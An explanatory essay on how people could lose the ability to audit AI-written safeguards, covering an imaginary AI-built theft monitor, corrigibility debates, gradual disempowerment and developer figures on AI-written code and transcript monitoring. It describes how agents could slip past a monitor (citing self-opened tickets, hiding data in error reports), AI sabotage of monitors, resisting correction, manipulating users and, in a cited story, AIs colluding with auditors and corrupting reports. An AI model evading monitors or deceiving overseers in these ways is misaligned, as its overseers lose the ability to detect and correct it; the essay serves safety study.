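# How people could lose the ability to audit AI safeguards that AI itself has built

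## What it means to lose the capacity to audit

Companies that develop AI systems test a new model before release, build and run programs that monitor it in use, and restrict what it can access. An AI system's control infrastructure is the software, tests, monitors and procedures that people use to check, limit and stop it. Each part of that infrastructure is a safeguard.

Until recently, people wrote these safeguards themselves. As developers hand more of their programming to AI systems, those systems also write some of the safeguards, and it becomes less certain that any person can find out whether a given safeguard works. Auditing capacity is people's ability to find this out. It requires skill, time, access and tools, and an organisation can lose it while all its safeguards still pass their tests.

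### Three ordinary safeguards

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could break into a computer network. Engineers give the model break-in exercises on isolated machines, and a scoring program counts how many it completes. The developer has decided beforehand what score will trigger stricter protections. If the scoring program doesn't count a successful break-in because the method was unusual, the model appears weaker than it is and the stricter protections stay off.

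After release, a monitor checks what an AI agent does. An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, running commands and editing files. The monitor is a separate program, often a language model, that reads the record of those steps and scores how suspicious each one is. If a score exceeds some threshold, the monitor alerts a person or halts the agent.

The third safeguard is the code that restricts an agent's access. When the agent tries to open a file or contact a website, this code checks the request against a list of permissions and allows or refuses it. It applies the list mechanically, so its behaviour is predictable, but a wrong entry stays wrong until somebody notices it.

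Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures that act before or during use, such as limits that software enforces. They class adversarial testing before release and automatic alerts as "oversight", which prevents nothing until it triggers a control. Control infrastructure includes both, and people link them, since somebody has to make sense of an alert and then act on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise hold that intervention requires both the understanding to see that action is necessary and the power to take it. They warn of an illusion of control where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. Losing the capacity to audit produces a different illusion, in which staff have a working stop button but no sound basis for deciding when to press it.

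### Four abilities

The capacity to audit a safeguard consists of the abilities to understand it, test it by means its builder did not supply, maintain it, and rebuild it without the builder.

Understanding a system involves more than reading its code. Manheim and Homewood include knowing its inputs and outputs, its components, how they interact, and how the whole responds to different kinds of change. They also explain why extra reviewers cannot make up for a lack of understanding. A second reviewer can catch an error that the first missed through ordinary fallibility, but further review does not help if the reviewers lack the understanding to recognise that type of failure.

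People test by outside means because a test can share the faults of the thing it tests. A second thermometer from the same faulty batch will give the same wrong reading as the first. A check is independent if its errors come from a different source than those of the thing it checks.

Maintaining and rebuilding a safeguard are also part of auditing it, though less obviously. A safeguard may stop working within months because the system it guards has changed, and people who cannot adjust it will have trouble finding out whether it still works. Rebuilding is the most demanding of the four. If engineers succeed, that is good evidence that they fully understood the safeguard, and they can use the second version as an independent check by running both versions on the same records and investigating every disagreement. No organisation would rebuild all its safeguards. The ability to rebuild one matters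 most when the original builder becomes unavailable or falls under suspicion.

People can have one of these abilities and lack another. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. Her example was an airline reservation system, which may be clear to the clerks who use it every day and opaque to the analysts who have to modify it. No one person needs all four abilities. Engineers have always divided such knowledge among themselves, and the capacity to audit survives as long as some group of people who can contact one another has all four between them.

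### A monitor that an AI wrote

An imaginary company uses AI agents to maintain its billing software. An engineer asks a coding model for a monitor that will catch any agent copying customer data out of the company. Within an hour, the model produces the monitor and 1,000 test records of agent activity, half harmless and half showing theft. The monitor flags 490 of the 500 thefts and only 5 of the harmless records. The engineer reads the code, finds it sensible and switches the monitor on.

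Over the following year, the model revises the monitor dozens of times. The suspicion score now combines about forty partial scores, whose weights the model has tuned to the test records. One partial score lowers the suspicion of any action that cites a work ticket, because in the test records the harmless actions cited tickets and the thefts did not. But the company's agents can open tickets, so an agent could make a theft look less suspicious by opening a ticket and citing it. Anyone who understood the scoring would quickly notice this flaw, but nobody reads the scoring any more, and the monitor still catches 490 of 500 thefts.

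The model that wrote the monitor also produced the test records. Suppose an agent could hide customer data inside error reports that go to an outside supplier, and the model left this route out of both the monitor and the tests. If one real theft in ten took this route, the monitor would catch about 88 per cent of thefts (98 per cent of the other nine-tenths), while its test result stayed at 98 per cent. Reading real records at random would seldom expose the gap. If one record in 10,000 contains a theft, a random sample of 1,000 contains none about nine times in ten. A security engineer could run a better independent check by inventing thefts of her own, planting them among real records and counting how many the monitor misses. The company loses that option if nobody on its staff has kept up the skill (deskilling), or if the records have grown so long that staff read only the same model's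 summaries of them.

Then the company replaces its billing software, and activity records arrive in a new format. The monitor needs changes in a dozen places. Engineers would need several weeks of study to make them, so they ask the model instead, and it changes the monitor and the test records together until the tests pass again. A pass now shows only that the new monitor agrees with the new tests. No person has checked whether either still describes theft. Manheim and Homewood doubt that people can meaningfully oversee a language model's changes to complex software as it makes them, since even the active developers of such software often do not understand what a change will do. They point out that unit tests and formal guarantees remain possible. That is a fair answer when the tests come from a source other than the model, but in this company the model changed the tests itself.

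Finally, the supplier of the model finds a serious fault in it that puts all its past work in doubt. The company wants a replacement monitor built independently of the old one, but nobody wrote down what the monitor had to catch. That knowledge exists only in the forty partial scores and the tests that match them, so the engineers can either copy the old monitor's behaviour, errors included, or start afresh knowing less about data theft than their predecessors did. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1976) described a similar problem in a computer centre that depends on the one programmer able to maintain his own program. He compared the programmer to a bank clerk who alone knows the combination of the safe. The imaginary company could ask a different model for a new monitor, which would help to the extent that the second model's blind spots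 differ from the first's.

### Why this failure needs no deception

A company could lose the capacity to audit its safeguards even if the model that built them were perfectly honest. Much research on AI safety concerns models that deceive on purpose, such as one that behaves well only during tests or writes a monitor with a gap it intends to use later. The coding model in the example carried out each request without deceiving anyone, and the faults in its work were the sort that a hurried human programmer might also leave. An honest model would answer truthfully if asked whether the monitor trusts tickets that agents open themselves, but someone at the company would need to know enough to ask that question.

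But bad intent would be harder to find in such a company. The rule about work tickets looks the same whether it came from careless tuning or sabotage. To tell which, investigators would have to trace the revisions, ask what each one was for and check whether the gaps are where an agent could benefit from them. This takes an understanding that the company no longer has.

An audit that finds nothing is less informative when the auditors are less able to detect sabotage. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that a model has sabotaged a monitor, and *d* the chance that the auditors would find the sabotage if it were there. Assume they never raise a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance of sabotage is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). With *p* at 5 per cent and *d* at 90 per cent, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 0.5 per cent. With *d* at 10 per cent, the chance remains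 about 4.5 per cent. The two clean reports would look alike, so a company that no longer knows its own *d* cannot tell how much a clean report lowers the chance of sabotage.

### Forster, Wiener and Weizenbaum

E. M. Forster worried about this kind of dependence in his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people live underground in the care of a single Machine. Its designers left full directions when they died, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion of them. When the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the rest of the Machine, needs repair itself, people can complain about it only through its own committee. The story is fiction and gives no reason to think this outcome is likely, but the committee clearly illustrates the lack of an independent check.

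Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), made the argument about real machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He held that people might not understand what a machine had done until long after it had finished its task, when their criticism would come too late to matter. He added that automatic programming leaves designers and operators unable to follow many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. His evidence was modest, mainly checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He also drew a comparison with ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because he gets no signals from his limbs about their position. Similarly, people may have a working stop button but lack the information to know when to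 press it.

Wiener worried mostly about speed. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) quoted Wiener at length but shifted the emphasis to size and staff turnover. He argued that most of the programmers of a very large government or military program had left by the time it came into use, and that people then made decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly or could substantially change without breaking the system. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) has a chapter on the subject, "Incomprehensible Programs". A University of St Andrews lecture, *What computers shouldn't do*, summarises the book as arguing that people should keep many decisions away from computers, especially because large AI programs are incomprehensible.

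In the 1972 article, Weizenbaum does not treat size alone as putting a program beyond audit. He exempts Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics, from his complaint because a user who disputed one of its results would, program errors aside, be disputing a mathematical theory that anyone could look up. He was troubled by patchwork programs with no theory behind them, because a user who doubts a result has nothing outside the program to check it against.

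AI-written safeguards differ from Weizenbaum's cases in two ways that make matters worse. Each part of the systems he described had once been clear to the person who wrote it, whereas no person may ever have understood the monitor in the example. People also became unable to change those systems, so they at least knew they had lost control. An AI system can keep revising a monitor that its owners don't understand, and they may take the ease of revision as a sign that they are in charge. AI does have one advantage, which is that it can explain and document its code at any time, while Weizenbaum's programmers had left and could not be questioned. Engineers still need an independent way to check whether the AI's explanation is true.

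## Whether AI help makes human control stronger or weaker over time

The imaginary company lost the ability to audit its monitor even though the coding model carried out every request. A better model might have prevented this by pointing out the flawed rule about work tickets, explaining it and offering to remove it. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), has made a more general version of this argument. If it is right, AI help should make human control stronger with each generation of systems.

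In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls an AI "corrigible" if it helps its users find out whether they built the right system and correct their mistakes. It also keeps them informed about its behaviour, leaves them in effective control, and helps ensure that their AI systems continue to do all this. Other writers often use the word more narrowly, for an AI that lets people switch it off.

### Why small errors might shrink

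Christiano starts with an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. The overseer normally wants the AI to stay correctable, so it shuts down when she presses the off button, and its designers need no special mechanism. Even an AI with a poor model of human values can predict that she wants it to stop when she presses the button, or that she does not want it to lie to her. Christiano adds that judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than inventing the deception.

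Christiano then considers AI systems that build other AI systems. An AI generally has reason to build successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences persists and may grow. A corrigible AI instead has reason to build successors that share its overseer's preferences. It knows these only approximately, but it also knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Christiano concludes that developers do not have to hit an exact target, because an AI that starts close enough will move towards acceptable behaviour. He calls this range of good enough starting points a broad basin of attraction.

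His argument is informal, but a calculation shows how much the outcome depends on the rate of repair. Suppose each generation of a system keeps a fraction *r* of its predecessor's flaws and adds *d* new ones. The number of flaws settles at *d* / (1 − *r*). If each generation repairs half of the flaws it inherits and adds one, a system that starts with 8 flaws has 5 in the next generation, then 3.5, and eventually about 2. If each generation repairs only a tenth, the number rises to about 10, and with no repair it rises without limit.

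Christiano excludes an AI that cooperates only to further its own long-term goals. If those goals differ even slightly from the overseer's, the AI has a reason to resist correction, so a small error leads to conflict.

### Objections to the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on corrigibility, argued that people should not rely on corrigibility unless the principle behind it is simple enough for them to formalise and check themselves. He warned that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it became more intelligent and reconsidered the same principle. Christiano replied that he expected training to build corrigibility into the way an AI reasons, rather than the AI considering it as an explicit principle.

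In a later exchange, Yudkowsky argued that deference is unnatural for an intelligent mind. He compared it to believing that 51 (3 × 17) is a prime number. A mind could hold that belief, but the more capable it became, the more of its other knowledge would conflict with the belief, and examples labelled by people would be a poor way to instil it. Christiano answered that he planned to require corrigibility on all inputs rather than rely on it carrying over to new situations. He expected researchers to try many versions on small systems whose failure would not be catastrophic. Without measurements behind either figure, he put the chance that alignment methods would scale well as AI improves at more than one in three, and took Yudkowsky to be over 90 per cent confident that they would not.

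Another participant in these discussions described an AI that spends 99 per cent of its thinking on acting corrigibly and 1 per cent on looking for a safe moment to stop. Christiano agreed that such an AI lies outside the basin, but hoped that adversarial tests, mathematical verification or inspection of the model's internal workings would expose it. His argument therefore depends on people being able to audit their AI, because helpful behaviour alone would not show them whether it is in the basin.

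Christiano also debated manipulation with several critics, including the cryptographer Wei Dai. The worry is that a persuasive AI could lead its user to any opinion in an hour of conversation. It would never have to resist being shut down if it could make sure that nobody wanted to shut it down. Christiano answered that people can ask what the AI is trying to achieve. By his account, an AI is not corrigible if it chooses its words to make him value something and he would have refused had he known. This test does not cover an AI that changes its user's views without trying to. For example, an engineer who reads one model's explanations every day may absorb its assumptions about what counts as data theft.

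*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) treats the basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering, in which engineers test a design, work to understand the problems they find, and then design fixes. Corrigibility matters because an AI without it would have reason to interfere with this process. On this reading, corrigibility only keeps the AI from interfering with repairs, and engineers still cannot complete those repairs if they no longer understand the problems. They could rely on an AI to understand the problems for them, but in a late 2021 debate with Shah about alignment, Yudkowsky held that an AI able to do better alignment research would already be dangerous. People would then need to trust that AI before it had helped them work out whether they should.

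The AI Christiano describes serves its users' short-term preferences, so if they are unhappy with how correctable it is, it must have misread them. But in the company example, engineers with a deadline may be happy with a monitor they do not understand, and an AI that gives it to them has not misread anything. A reader commenting on *Corrigibility* argued more generally that a series of steps could lead to a terrible result even if the overseer preferred each step, given the one before, and doubted that anyone could rule this out. Christiano could reply that people also prefer to stay in control, so a corrigible AI would warn them. An early warning would help, but after many such steps people may no longer be able to judge a warning.

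### The argument that control weakens

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. AI systems build safeguards faster than people can learn how those safeguards work.
2. Skills decay when people stop using them.
3. Each new safeguard presupposes that earlier ones work.
4. Going back to safeguards that people understand becomes too costly.

If all four conditions hold, people lose more of their ability to audit each year, and by the time they notice, recovering it is no longer practical.

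Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is one of the fullest illustrations of how control could weaken. In the story, AI systems take over factories, investment and weapons design, and people who can no longer follow the details judge them by results. Early failures are easy to fix. A financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city while corrupting the communications that would have revealed it. People respond by penalising fraud discovered later, adding satellites and other sensors, and auditing the auditors. These remedies work, but AI systems increasingly build and maintain them. Eventually, people's only evidence that the arrangements work is that nobody is dying. The systems for detecting problems then fail without any report showing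 it, and people permanently lose control.

Christiano's story assumes harder alignment, a more competent response to AI from society and a worse outcome than he expected. He placed it at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count and did not offer it as a forecast. He also left out the alignment work that AI assistants might do, which is the kind of help his earlier argument relies on. The story is consistent with that argument because its AI systems are not corrigible and aim to ensure that nothing ever looks wrong to people.

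Control can also weaken when the AI has no such aim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. One of the risks it describes is over-reliance. Teams first use AI for low-risk work such as unit tests and documentation. As it builds a good record, they give it more autonomy and less supervision, until it does the work of senior engineers and writes most of the new software. The organisation then loses the ability to recognise when something has gone wrong, even if the model remains aligned. The reviewers call this highly plausible without robust oversight, though they think active countermeasures can resist it. They do not claim that it has happened at Google DeepMind.

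*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. AI may also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do, and trouble in one system can spread to the others, until people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to a developer's control infrastructure, which staff can direct partly because they are needed to build and run it.

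### How well the premises hold

The first premise is hard to dispute as a claim about speed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years to develop and cannot be copied directly, while a company can duplicate an AI system for the price of the computing. People who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano expects AI to take over that work too. Still, a company does not have to use safeguards as fast as AI can write them. It could refuse to switch on a new monitor until one of its engineers can explain it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to competitors that give AI more authority. It is uncertain how strongly this applies to safeguards, since a firm that neglects them also risks an expensive accident.

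The second premise concerns skills that people have stopped using, so it doesn't apply to a company that keeps its engineers in practice, for instance by having them build one monitor a year without AI. But auditing capacity can also shrink even if no one forgets anything. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take over the work. Experienced auditors then retire without trained successors. The reasoning is sound, but Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

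Whether the third premise holds depends on how engineers arrange the safeguards. If a conclusion about safety is sound only when ten safeguards all work, and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is about 82 per cent. With thirty safeguards, it falls to about 55 per cent. Adding safeguards that back each other up makes failure less likely. If two monitors each miss 2 per cent of thefts and their errors are independent, only 0.04 per cent of thefts get past both. Engineers can also test a long chain from end to end by planting invented thefts and checking whether they trigger an alert. People in Christiano's story can no longer do this by the end, when they cannot tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system.

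The fourth premise is weakest for a single company that acts early, because it can rebuild one monitor in weeks without giving up AI. Going back would be much harder for an entire economy. In Christiano's story, people could still shut everything down for a while and let experts work out what is happening, but a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant. Even that forecast comes from AI systems that people there cannot check. Handing the problem to a government may not help, because Kulveit and colleagues expect any review of AI decisions inside government to depend on yet more AI. Rivals would each give up less if they agreed to slow down together, and slower change would leave more time to solve such problems. Christiano guessed that the transition would take 3 to 30 years, set his story near the fast end, and thought a much slower version would be significantly less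 frightening.

Each of the four premises is likely to hold where nobody spends money or time to prevent it, but none is inevitable. A company could prevent the outcome the argument predicts by intervening at any of several points.

### Technology that no one person understands

One reply is that AI systems are simply more specialists, of the kind people already rely on. Nobody understands every part of an airliner or a power grid, yet people use both safely because specialists each know their part and common standards join the parts together. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee, which people can reliably buy because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas each do a share of the work.

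The reply holds where a developer's engineers collectively understand its control infrastructure, but it does not cover a safeguard that no person understands. Besides supplying knowledge, human specialists can object when something seems wrong. A logistics worker may report a suspicious shipment, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that officials and soldiers can question or refuse orders. When AI takes over these jobs, fewer people are in a position to notice problems. AI systems could report problems too, but people would have to check whether those reports were reliable.

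People can learn whether a technology is safe without understanding how it works, provided its results are frequent and easy to see. Surgeons used general anaesthetics for generations before scientists could explain how they act, and doctors learned which ones were safe by watching patients. If 300 operations in a row pass without a death from the anaesthetic, doctors can be about 95 per cent confident that the death rate is below 1 per cent. A safeguard against an event that happens once in ten years can't be tested this way, because there are too few results to observe. If a decade passes without a known incident, the safeguard may have worked, but it's also possible that nobody attacked or that an attack went unseen.

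Engineers can test a monitor by staging thefts for it to catch. If it catches 300 out of 300, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of thefts of that kind. The figure applies only to the kinds of theft they have thought of, and thinking of new ones takes much the same knowledge as understanding the monitor.

### AI as teacher, writer and simplifier

Another reply is that AI can add to human understanding as well as exceed it. The model that wrote the monitor could document the monitor's forty partial scores overnight, answer an engineer's questions for as long as she liked, and give her exercises.

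The engineer can test the model's explanation by using it to predict how the monitor will score fifty new records, then running the monitor and comparing the results. If her predictions are right, the explanation is a good guide to records like those, whoever wrote it. She would want to choose the records herself, since the model might choose ones on which its explanation happens to work.

Simplification may help more than teaching, because it reduces what people have to learn. Suppose the model replaces the forty partial scores with ten plain rules, and the new monitor catches 95 per cent of the 500 test thefts instead of 98 per cent. The engineer can now read the rules in an afternoon, see that none of them relies on a ticket that an agent opened, and change them herself when the format of the records changes. A company that judges monitors only by test scores would reject the simpler monitor.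 AI can also sometimes produce results that people can verify without understanding how it reached them, such as a mathematical proof that a small program checks.

Christiano's story ends badly even though people in it are better educated than ever and have extremely capable AI tutors. Their understanding improves far more slowly than the automated world changes. Explanations also stop settling disputes. When people investigate an alleged danger, some AI auditors report that all is well, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem that they cannot demonstrate in terms people would understand. By then, people cannot tell a real warning from a false one. The story is not evidence that teaching would fall behind, but anyone who argues that AI teaching will preserve human control has to show that people's understanding would grow at least as fast as the systems it has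 to cover, not just that people would be better informed than before.

### Two rates of growth

A developer could complete more audits every year while its control grew weaker. Suppose it has 200 safeguards that each need a yearly audit, and its staff can do 240 audits a year. AI tools raise the staff's capacity by 30 per cent a year, while AI agents raise the number of safeguards by 50 per cent a year. After one year, the staff can still audit all 300 safeguards. After two years they can audit about 406 of 450, and after five years about 890 of 1,520, or 59 per cent. By then the staff would be doing more than four times as many audits as at the start, so a manager who counted only completed audits would conclude that control had improved. If the two growth rates were swapped, the staff would have more spare capacity every year.

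The 30 per cent should include only audits that could have exposed a fault. If the staff's tools run on the same model that wrote the safeguards, some of the apparent gain may only reflect consistency between that model's outputs. However, simplification slows the growth in what needs checking, and a company can slow it further by refusing safeguards that its engineers cannot explain. Christiano's argument from corrigibility and the argument from the four premises can both be right about the kinds of AI use they describe. They differ over whether AI will increase what people can independently check faster than it increases what needs checking.

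## How Anthropic and OpenAI use AI to build and check their own safeguards

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described a case in its own work that resembles the imaginary company's monitor. When it releases a model, it publishes a system card, a long document on how it tested the model and what it found. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Evaluation infrastructure is the code and data a developer uses to measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Staff gave the model this work through Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude read, edit and run programs.

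Test scores depend heavily on that code. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results to it. On one automated test, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one, so a developer that tried only the standard scaffold would have badly underestimated the model. Small repairs can also change a score. Suppose the program that runs a test crashes on one attempt in ten, and the model changes the program to record those attempts as failures. The error messages stop and the engineer moves on, but a model that really succeeds 60 per cent of the time now scores 54 per cent.

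One of Anthropic's thresholds for stricter safeguards is a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 scored too high on the benchmark tasks for Anthropic to rule out that ability from scores alone, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. It also considered all its cybersecurity tests saturated, meaning they could no longer measure progress. A developer in that position has to write harder tests, probably with help from the model it wants to test.

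Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking that Opus 4.6's work on its own tests posed no significant risk. It believes that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in this one. Both reasons address sabotage, but an honest model can also make the mistake with the crashed attempts. The second reason is slightly circular because some of the evidence about the model's goals came from Anthropic's own tests. Other evidence came from outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and from Anthropic's observations of the model in pilot use.

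Anthropic warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It said it was monitoring this risk and developing ways to reduce it. But the passage does not include the number of changes Opus 4.6 made or how many of them a person read, so it does not show how much the test results depended on those changes.

### Eight times as much code

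Four months later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines, and regards the figure as conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures cover all the company's code, and safeguards may differ from the average, but they give some idea of how fast the amount that needs checking is growing.

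If engineers spend as much time reading code as before, they now have an eighth as much time for each line. An engineer who once read 400 lines in two hours had 18 seconds per line, and with 3,200 lines she has just over two.

She may now read for longer because she writes less. Suppose she used to write for four hours a day and now spends those hours reading as well. She would have nearly seven seconds per line, about three-eighths of what she had before. She would have no writing time left to shift to reading, so any further growth in code would reduce the time per line. Anthropic already calls human review a new bottleneck.

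Anthropic cautions that an eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because line counts measure only quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would have without any AI, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. This caveat matters more for estimating how fast AI research is speeding up than for auditing, because an auditor has to read the unnecessary lines as well as the useful ones.

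Anthropic is addressing its shortage of human code reviewers mainly by having an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge. When Anthropic re-examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before release.

That is an improvement, because each of those bugs had already got past the company's engineers and tests. But it would not by itself make up for the growth in code. If eight times as much code contained such bugs at the old rate, a reviewer that stopped a third of them would still let through more than five times as many as before. Many Anthropic staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, so there is no strong reason to expect a much lower rate yet. Anthropic does expect Claude's code to become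 better within the year.

The comparison with past incidents also covers only failures that somebody noticed. Users complain within minutes when a bug breaks a website, but if a bug makes a scoring program miss a tenth of a model's successes, everything appears to run normally and there may never be an incident to investigate. A retrospective study of scoring programs and monitors would need faults that engineers had planted deliberately. Where Claude wrote the code under review, the reviewer may share some of the writer's blind spots.

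Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. The company has much firmer evidence that Claude's code works. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. To judge whether engineers can understand and build on the code, Anthropic relies on the opinions of staff, who do not all agree. Auditing depends at least as much on people understanding the code as on the code working, because if nobody can follow it, people can only check its outputs.

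### How much staff still read

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that human researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take true ownership of research that models drive, and that he barely looked at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first has produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

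Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a scale of steps by which companies adopt AI. He placed Anthropic at step 3 and moving towards step 4. As Bodkin and colleagues describe the scale, at step 3 the development process runs automatically and people step in only when something signals a problem. Automatic reviews and controls on what the agents receive serve as guardrails. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them. Bodkin and colleagues object that neither step includes any check on whether people understand the work.

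These are remarks by a few individuals, and none of them measured how much code their colleagues read. Programmers long ago stopped reading the machine instructions that a compiler generates from their code, and software remained auditable. But a compiler translates a program that a person has written in full. When an engineer asks a model for "a monitor that catches data theft", the engineer leaves the definition of theft to the model, and someone who doesn't read the code may never learn that definition.

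Managing by exception suits faults that trigger an alarm. But a monitor that has stopped detecting something produces fewer alarms, so people who wait for alarms have less reason to check the monitor when it needs attention.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours of agent work for each eight-hour human day. A researcher who spent two hours a day reviewing this work would have less than five minutes for each hour of it.

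Over the previous six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This suggests that many researchers still follow the work closely enough to correct it. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that the intervention rate does not separate people who understood the code from people who saw a bad result and asked for another attempt. As models improve, the rate may fall because agents need less help or because researchers have stopped noticing when agents need it, and a manager could not tell which had happened from the rate alone.

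AI systems did much of the grading behind these figures. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. A Claude model judged whether Anthropic's programming sessions had succeeded. Another compared Claude's proposals for the next step in a research session with what the researcher had done, at 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It preferred the best model's proposal 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic then ran the same comparison at 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20 per cent of the time. The second comparison shows that the judge does not always favour AI, but it does not show how often the judge is right.

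OpenAI also found that its researchers ask one another for help less often. Fewer people attend the sessions where several teams help colleagues with experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts have fallen on one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have moved. It presents this as a sign that agents are good at solving infrastructure problems, which is probably correct. An Anthropic employee observed that work used to depend on small favours between people. Claude does these faster and nobody owes a favour in return, but each one it does is a lost chance for people to work together.

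This matters for auditing because knowledge of a large system is divided among its engineers. A specialist who answers colleagues' questions every week learns where the system is failing, and the colleagues learn whom to consult. If everyone asks an AI agent instead, each person may get a better answer, but the group may gradually lose track of who understands what. OpenAI's figures do not show that this has happened, and a company could prevent it with little effort by having specialists review a sample of the agents' answers.

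### The records that reach a person

Anthropic published similar measurements on 17 September. Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. Leading means that AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. AI led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close human direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic calculated these shares from internal records such as messages between staff.

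Around 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. One monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. A second system reads transcripts of the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

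People therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. They couldn't reasonably read all 100,000, which at ten minutes each would take more than 400 people working full time. Because people read so few, the step that picks the 50 is one of the most important safeguards in the company. If it consistently gave low priority to some kind of serious problem, the staff who read the top 50 would never see an example.

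They could test it by reading some of the transcripts that it had put aside. Reading a random 300 a week would take about 50 hours. If they found no serious problems, up to about 1 per cent of the transcripts put aside could still have them, as with the 300 staged thefts. That is nearly 1,000 transcripts a week. To lower that limit to 100 transcripts, they would have to read about 3,000 a week, which is full-time work for more than twelve people. Planting known problems would take less work.

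### Agents as safety researchers

AI may also find better ways to supervise AI, and the optimistic argument about control depends on this. During a sample week in July, Anthropic spent about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development on safety work. The share was about 12 per cent for AI-driven research, according to Raj. Anthropic calls computing power an imperfect measure of effort, since safety research can take a lot of time but little computing.

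In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety from start to finish. The problem was how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, which researchers study as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with other agents working in parallel, and tried again.

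Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling it recovered. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The score is (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor). For example, if the floor is 60 per cent of questions right and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a method that gets 65 per cent right recovers a quarter of the gap.

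Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97 per cent. With the floor and ceiling supposed above, the researchers' best method would get about 65 per cent of questions right, and the agents' more than 79. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or roughly $22 an hour. Two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in about a tenth as many hours, so the comparison does not show which would do better with equal time. But it shows that a company can buy a large amount of this research for less than a few weeks of researchers' pay.

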